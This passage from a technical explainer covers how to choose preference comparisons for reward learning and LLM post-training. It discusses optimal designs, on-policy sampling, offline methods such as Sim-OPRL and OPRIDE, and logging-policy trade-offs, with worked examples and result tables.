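For linear rewards, the error in a policy's value is at most the error of the fitted weights times the policy's coverage norm, and the choice of pairs mainly affects the coverage norm. Let z be the difference between the two feature vectors in a pair, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the log. A D-optimal design is the distribution over available pairs that maximises the determinant of Σ. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 proof that under this design the largest value of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over all available pairs equals d, the number of features. No design can make this maximum smaller, because the average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over the logged pairs is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is d.

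If the baseline is one fixed response per prompt, the feature difference between any policy and the baseline is an average of such z vectors, so every policy's squared coverage norm is at most d. The design therefore gives all-policy coverage, and even a greedy method has a useful guarantee.

With separate rewards for A, B and C, there are two independent directions, so d = 2. The optimal design compares each pair equally often.

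| Log of 1,000 comparisons | Comparisons with C | Largest zᵀΣ⁻¹z | Standard error, B against A | Standard error, C against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 20 | 51 | 0.095 | 0.49 |
| C raised to 0.20 | 320 | 4.1 | 0.106 | 0.13 |
| Each pair equally often | 667 | 2 | 0.094 | 0.098 |

Part of the gain in the last row comes from never pairing a response with itself.

A D-optimal design has the weakness of treating every direction as equally important. Adding the 100 useless responses from the earlier example, each with its own reward, raises d to 102. Comparing all pairs equally often then gives C against A a value of 102, which is twice as bad as in the original log.

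### Aiming the labels at the final policy

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs according to their effect on the trained policy. Generating responses is cheap and labelling them is expensive, so they generate a large pool from the reference policy, label only selected pairs and train with DPO. They prove that regularised regret is of order

tr(I Σ⁻¹)/n,

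where, for linear rewards, I is the covariance of the features under the best penalised policy. This fits the earlier formula, in which regularised regret is the variance of the reward error under a nearby policy, divided by 2β. Labels are most valuable in directions where that policy's responses vary. The upper bound holds for DPO with high probability once n is large enough. The matching lower bound applies to every estimator, on average over a prior for the true parameters.

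In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the trace is 2.53 for the original log and 0.50 when the labels are split equally among the pairs. The best design lowers it to 0.42 by giving 64% of the labels to A against B, 19% to B against C and 17% to A against C. The pair A and B gets the most labels because the penalised policy produces one of those two responses 96% of the time. Someone who cares about reward without the penalty would want more comparisons that include C.

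The best design depends on the unknown rewards, so Han and colleagues calculate it as if the reference policy were already optimal. They prove that the resulting design is nearly as good as the best one when the reference policy is close to the optimal policy. In the example, their design puts 80% of the labels on A against B and gives a trace of 0.46, about 11% above the minimum.

In their simulations, this substitute did almost as well as the design that used the true rewards. Drawing pairs from the reference policy, the usual practice, did poorly and in one setting barely improved with more labels. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends optimal designs to lists of items. Compared with that method, the new design reduced regularised regret by a further 4% to 44%, depending on the number of labels, in a test with 12 features and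 16 responses to each of 200 prompts.

The language-model tests are less decisive. Han and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With GPT-4.1 as judge, their selection gave higher win rates than an arbitrary selection of the same size. They did not test other designs on this task, so the result shows that selection helps but not that the trace is the best criterion. Liu and colleagues caution that such designs often rely on local approximations, and that nobody has fully studied how good these are for deep reward models.

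If labels arrive in batches, later choices can depend on earlier answers. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a wide confidence interval is harmless if it lies entirely above or below zero, since the order of the two responses is then settled. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

width of the interval on each side − |estimated reward difference|.

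Suppose one of d unrelated pairs has a reward difference of ε and the others have a difference of 1. Reducing all the intervals equally takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But their goal is to order every pair correctly, so a developer who cares about regret and can tolerate a loss of ε should stop labelling the near-tie sooner.

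### Letting each policy collect the next batch

A developer can sample each new batch from the latest policy instead of designing the pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* explains why this improves coverage without deliberate exploration. It analyses policies of the form π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(θ·φ(x, y)), and the target is the best KL-penalised policy. If the current weights are within distance r of the target's, the target's feature variance in any direction is at most e^(2r) times the current policy's. This bound falls to 1 at r = 0.

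After a round with n labels, the new squared distance is at most

a × c(r)/n,

where a depends on the number of features, the reward range and logarithms. If the batch is large enough to bring the policy closer, c(r) falls, so the same number of labels gives a smaller error in the next round.

For example, suppose c(r) = e^(2r), R = 3, and n is such that the first round cuts the bound on the distance from 3 to 1.5. The next three rounds reduce it to 0.33, 0.10 and 0.08. If all four batches came from the initial policy, the bound would be 0.75, and reaching 0.08 would take about 80 times as many labels.

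To shrink the distance by a factor η in every round, the theorem requires a batch size of at least order

d c(R)/(λη²),

up to logarithms, where λ is the target's smallest feature variance and β is of order 1/R. After K rounds, the squared distance is at most the larger of R²η^(2K) and a term of order R²d/(λη²n). The first term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while the second depends on the batch size. Ignoring dimension, reaching a distance ε takes the larger of R²/ε² and c(R) log(R/ε) labels in total, compared with c(R)/ε² for a fixed log in the worst case. On-policy sampling therefore doesn't remove the 1/ε² cost of precision, but it stops poor coverage from multiplying that cost. The first batch still has to be large enough to overcome the initial policy's coverage.

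When c(r) grows faster than r² at large distances, the batches can differ in size. A large first batch makes up for poor coverage, the following batches can get progressively smaller, and a large final batch provides precision.

The paper also constructs an offline sampler that provides coverage for later rounds. For each prompt, the sampler uses the distribution over responses that minimises the largest coverage norm, with features measured relative to their average. A second optimal design sets how often to use each prompt. Together, the two designs keep every response's squared norm at or below d². The learner draws half of each batch from this sampler and half from the current policy. Two rounds of order dR²/ε² labels each then achieve an error of ε, measured by how rewards vary under the target policy. This label requirement does not include a coverage coefficient.

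The sampler's distribution can be computed before training starts, but this requires solving a design problem for every prompt over all its possible responses. The paper's experiments test on-policy training, not this sampler. For numerical rewards, *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) describes a method that combines a log with new choices by acting pessimistically at first and exploring more later.

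### When the behaviour is logged and only labels can be bought

In medicine or robotics, trying out a new policy may be unsafe, but experts can still judge recorded behaviour. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) ask which trajectories to show these experts.

The direct approach is to label pairs from the log. The part of the regret bound due to reward error then has the same form as in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee for FREEHAND, with the same coverage factor C_r. Choosing the pairs on which the fitted models disagree most can reduce this part by a constant factor, but it may not help on hard problems.

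Pace and colleagues' alternative, Sim-OPRL, first uses the log to build a simulator of how actions change the situation. It then finds the policies that would be best under some reward function consistent with the labels so far, and picks the two whose trajectories have the most uncertain comparison. Finally, it simulates a trajectory from each and asks an expert to compare them. The bound on reward error loses the factor C_r, because the labels now concern behaviour that the best policy might produce. More labels cannot reduce the bound's term for simulator error, which depends on how well the log covers the best policy.

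The next table gives the average number of labels needed to come within 20 points of the best return, with returns scaled from 0 to 100.

| Task | Uncertain pairs from the log | Sim-OPRL | Trials in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

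A developer doesn't need a simulator for single responses from a language model, because they can generate a response from any candidate policy. Applying Sim-OPRL's idea then means labelling new responses from policies that might be best.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, keep to the logged trajectories but choose pairs by their value to the policy. They train several reward models on resampled labels, and a value function V for each. They then pick the trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that maximise

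|[V_i(τ₁) − V_j(τ₁)] − [V_i(τ₂) − V_j(τ₂)]|.

This is large when two models disagree about how much better one trajectory is than the other. During policy training, OPRIDE also gives less weight to future rewards where the value estimates vary most, which is a form of pessimism.

With N logged trajectories, K labels and an effective horizon of h steps, their theorem bounds regret by the sum of two terms, up to logarithms and class sizes:

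h √(C†/N) + √(κ d_E h/K).

C† measures how well the log covers the relevant behaviour, and d_E, the Eluder dimension, measures how many informative questions the reward class allows. A large log shrinks the first term even if it has no labels. However, the theorem applies to a version that samples new trajectories from selected policies, not the version that picks pairs from the log.

With only ten labels per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten Meta-World robot tasks, against 57.0 for the next best method and 30.4 for choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models. On six maze tasks, the averages were 56.8, 52.8 and 27.1, in the same order. Another test, on seven robot tasks, varied only how pairs were chosen. OPRIDE's rule averaged 83.5, random choice 58.1 and disagreement between reward models 56.8. Choosing pairs to reduce uncertainty about the reward was no better than choosing them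 at random in this test, although it had helped in the experiments by Pace and colleagues.

The ten labels explain only part of these scores. On a pushing task, training with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, nearly the same as OPRIDE's 59.1, because offline algorithms tend to stay close to the logged behaviour. On a sweeping task, the labels clearly mattered, since training with zero reward scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5.

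### Good responses or varied ones?

A logging policy that serves real users should give good answers, but it must also try the alternatives that a later policy might choose. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study this trade-off for a simpler task, which is to estimate the value of a given policy from numerical rewards of 0 or 1. Their estimator multiplies each logged reward by the density ratio π(y)/μ(y). For one prompt and n logged responses, its variance is

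(1/n) [Σ_y π(y)² m(y)/μ(y) − J(π)²],

where m(y) is the response's average reward. The best logging probabilities are proportional to π(y)√m(y).

Suppose two responses have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. If the evaluated policy chooses the better one 90% of the time, that response should make up 96% of the log. If the policy chooses it only 10% of the time, it should make up 25%. In both cases, the best log contains the better response more often than the policy would produce it, and gives a more precise estimate than running the policy. When the designer knows neither the policy nor the rewards, uniform logging is best in the worst case, but it can require far more data. In a simulation with 10,000 possible actions, 1,000 observations focused on promising actions gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 uniform ones.

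The coverage part of this result also applies to preferences. If every m(y) is 1, the bracket becomes C(π) − 1, so the variance depends on the same coefficient as the error of a reward model. When the designer has several candidate policies, Douglas and colleagues replace π(y) with the square root of the average of π(y)². If one candidate always chooses B, the other always chooses C, and the two are weighted equally, this rule logs each response half of the time when we ignore rewards. Both policies then have a coverage coefficient of 2.

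The preference for high rewards does not apply in the same way to comparisons, because a comparison is informative only if the two responses differ, while a numerical reward of 1 is informative by itself. Suppose the logging policy produces C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each. Its average reward is 0.925, compared with 0.36 when C has a probability of 0.20. But 815 of 1,000 comparisons pair a response with itself, and the standard error of C's reward relative to A is 0.23 instead of 0.13. Pace and colleagues saw a similar effect in their star-shaped test problem. Learning generally took the fewest labels with near-optimal logs, but a log from the optimal policy alone had too little variety for the reward to be learned well.
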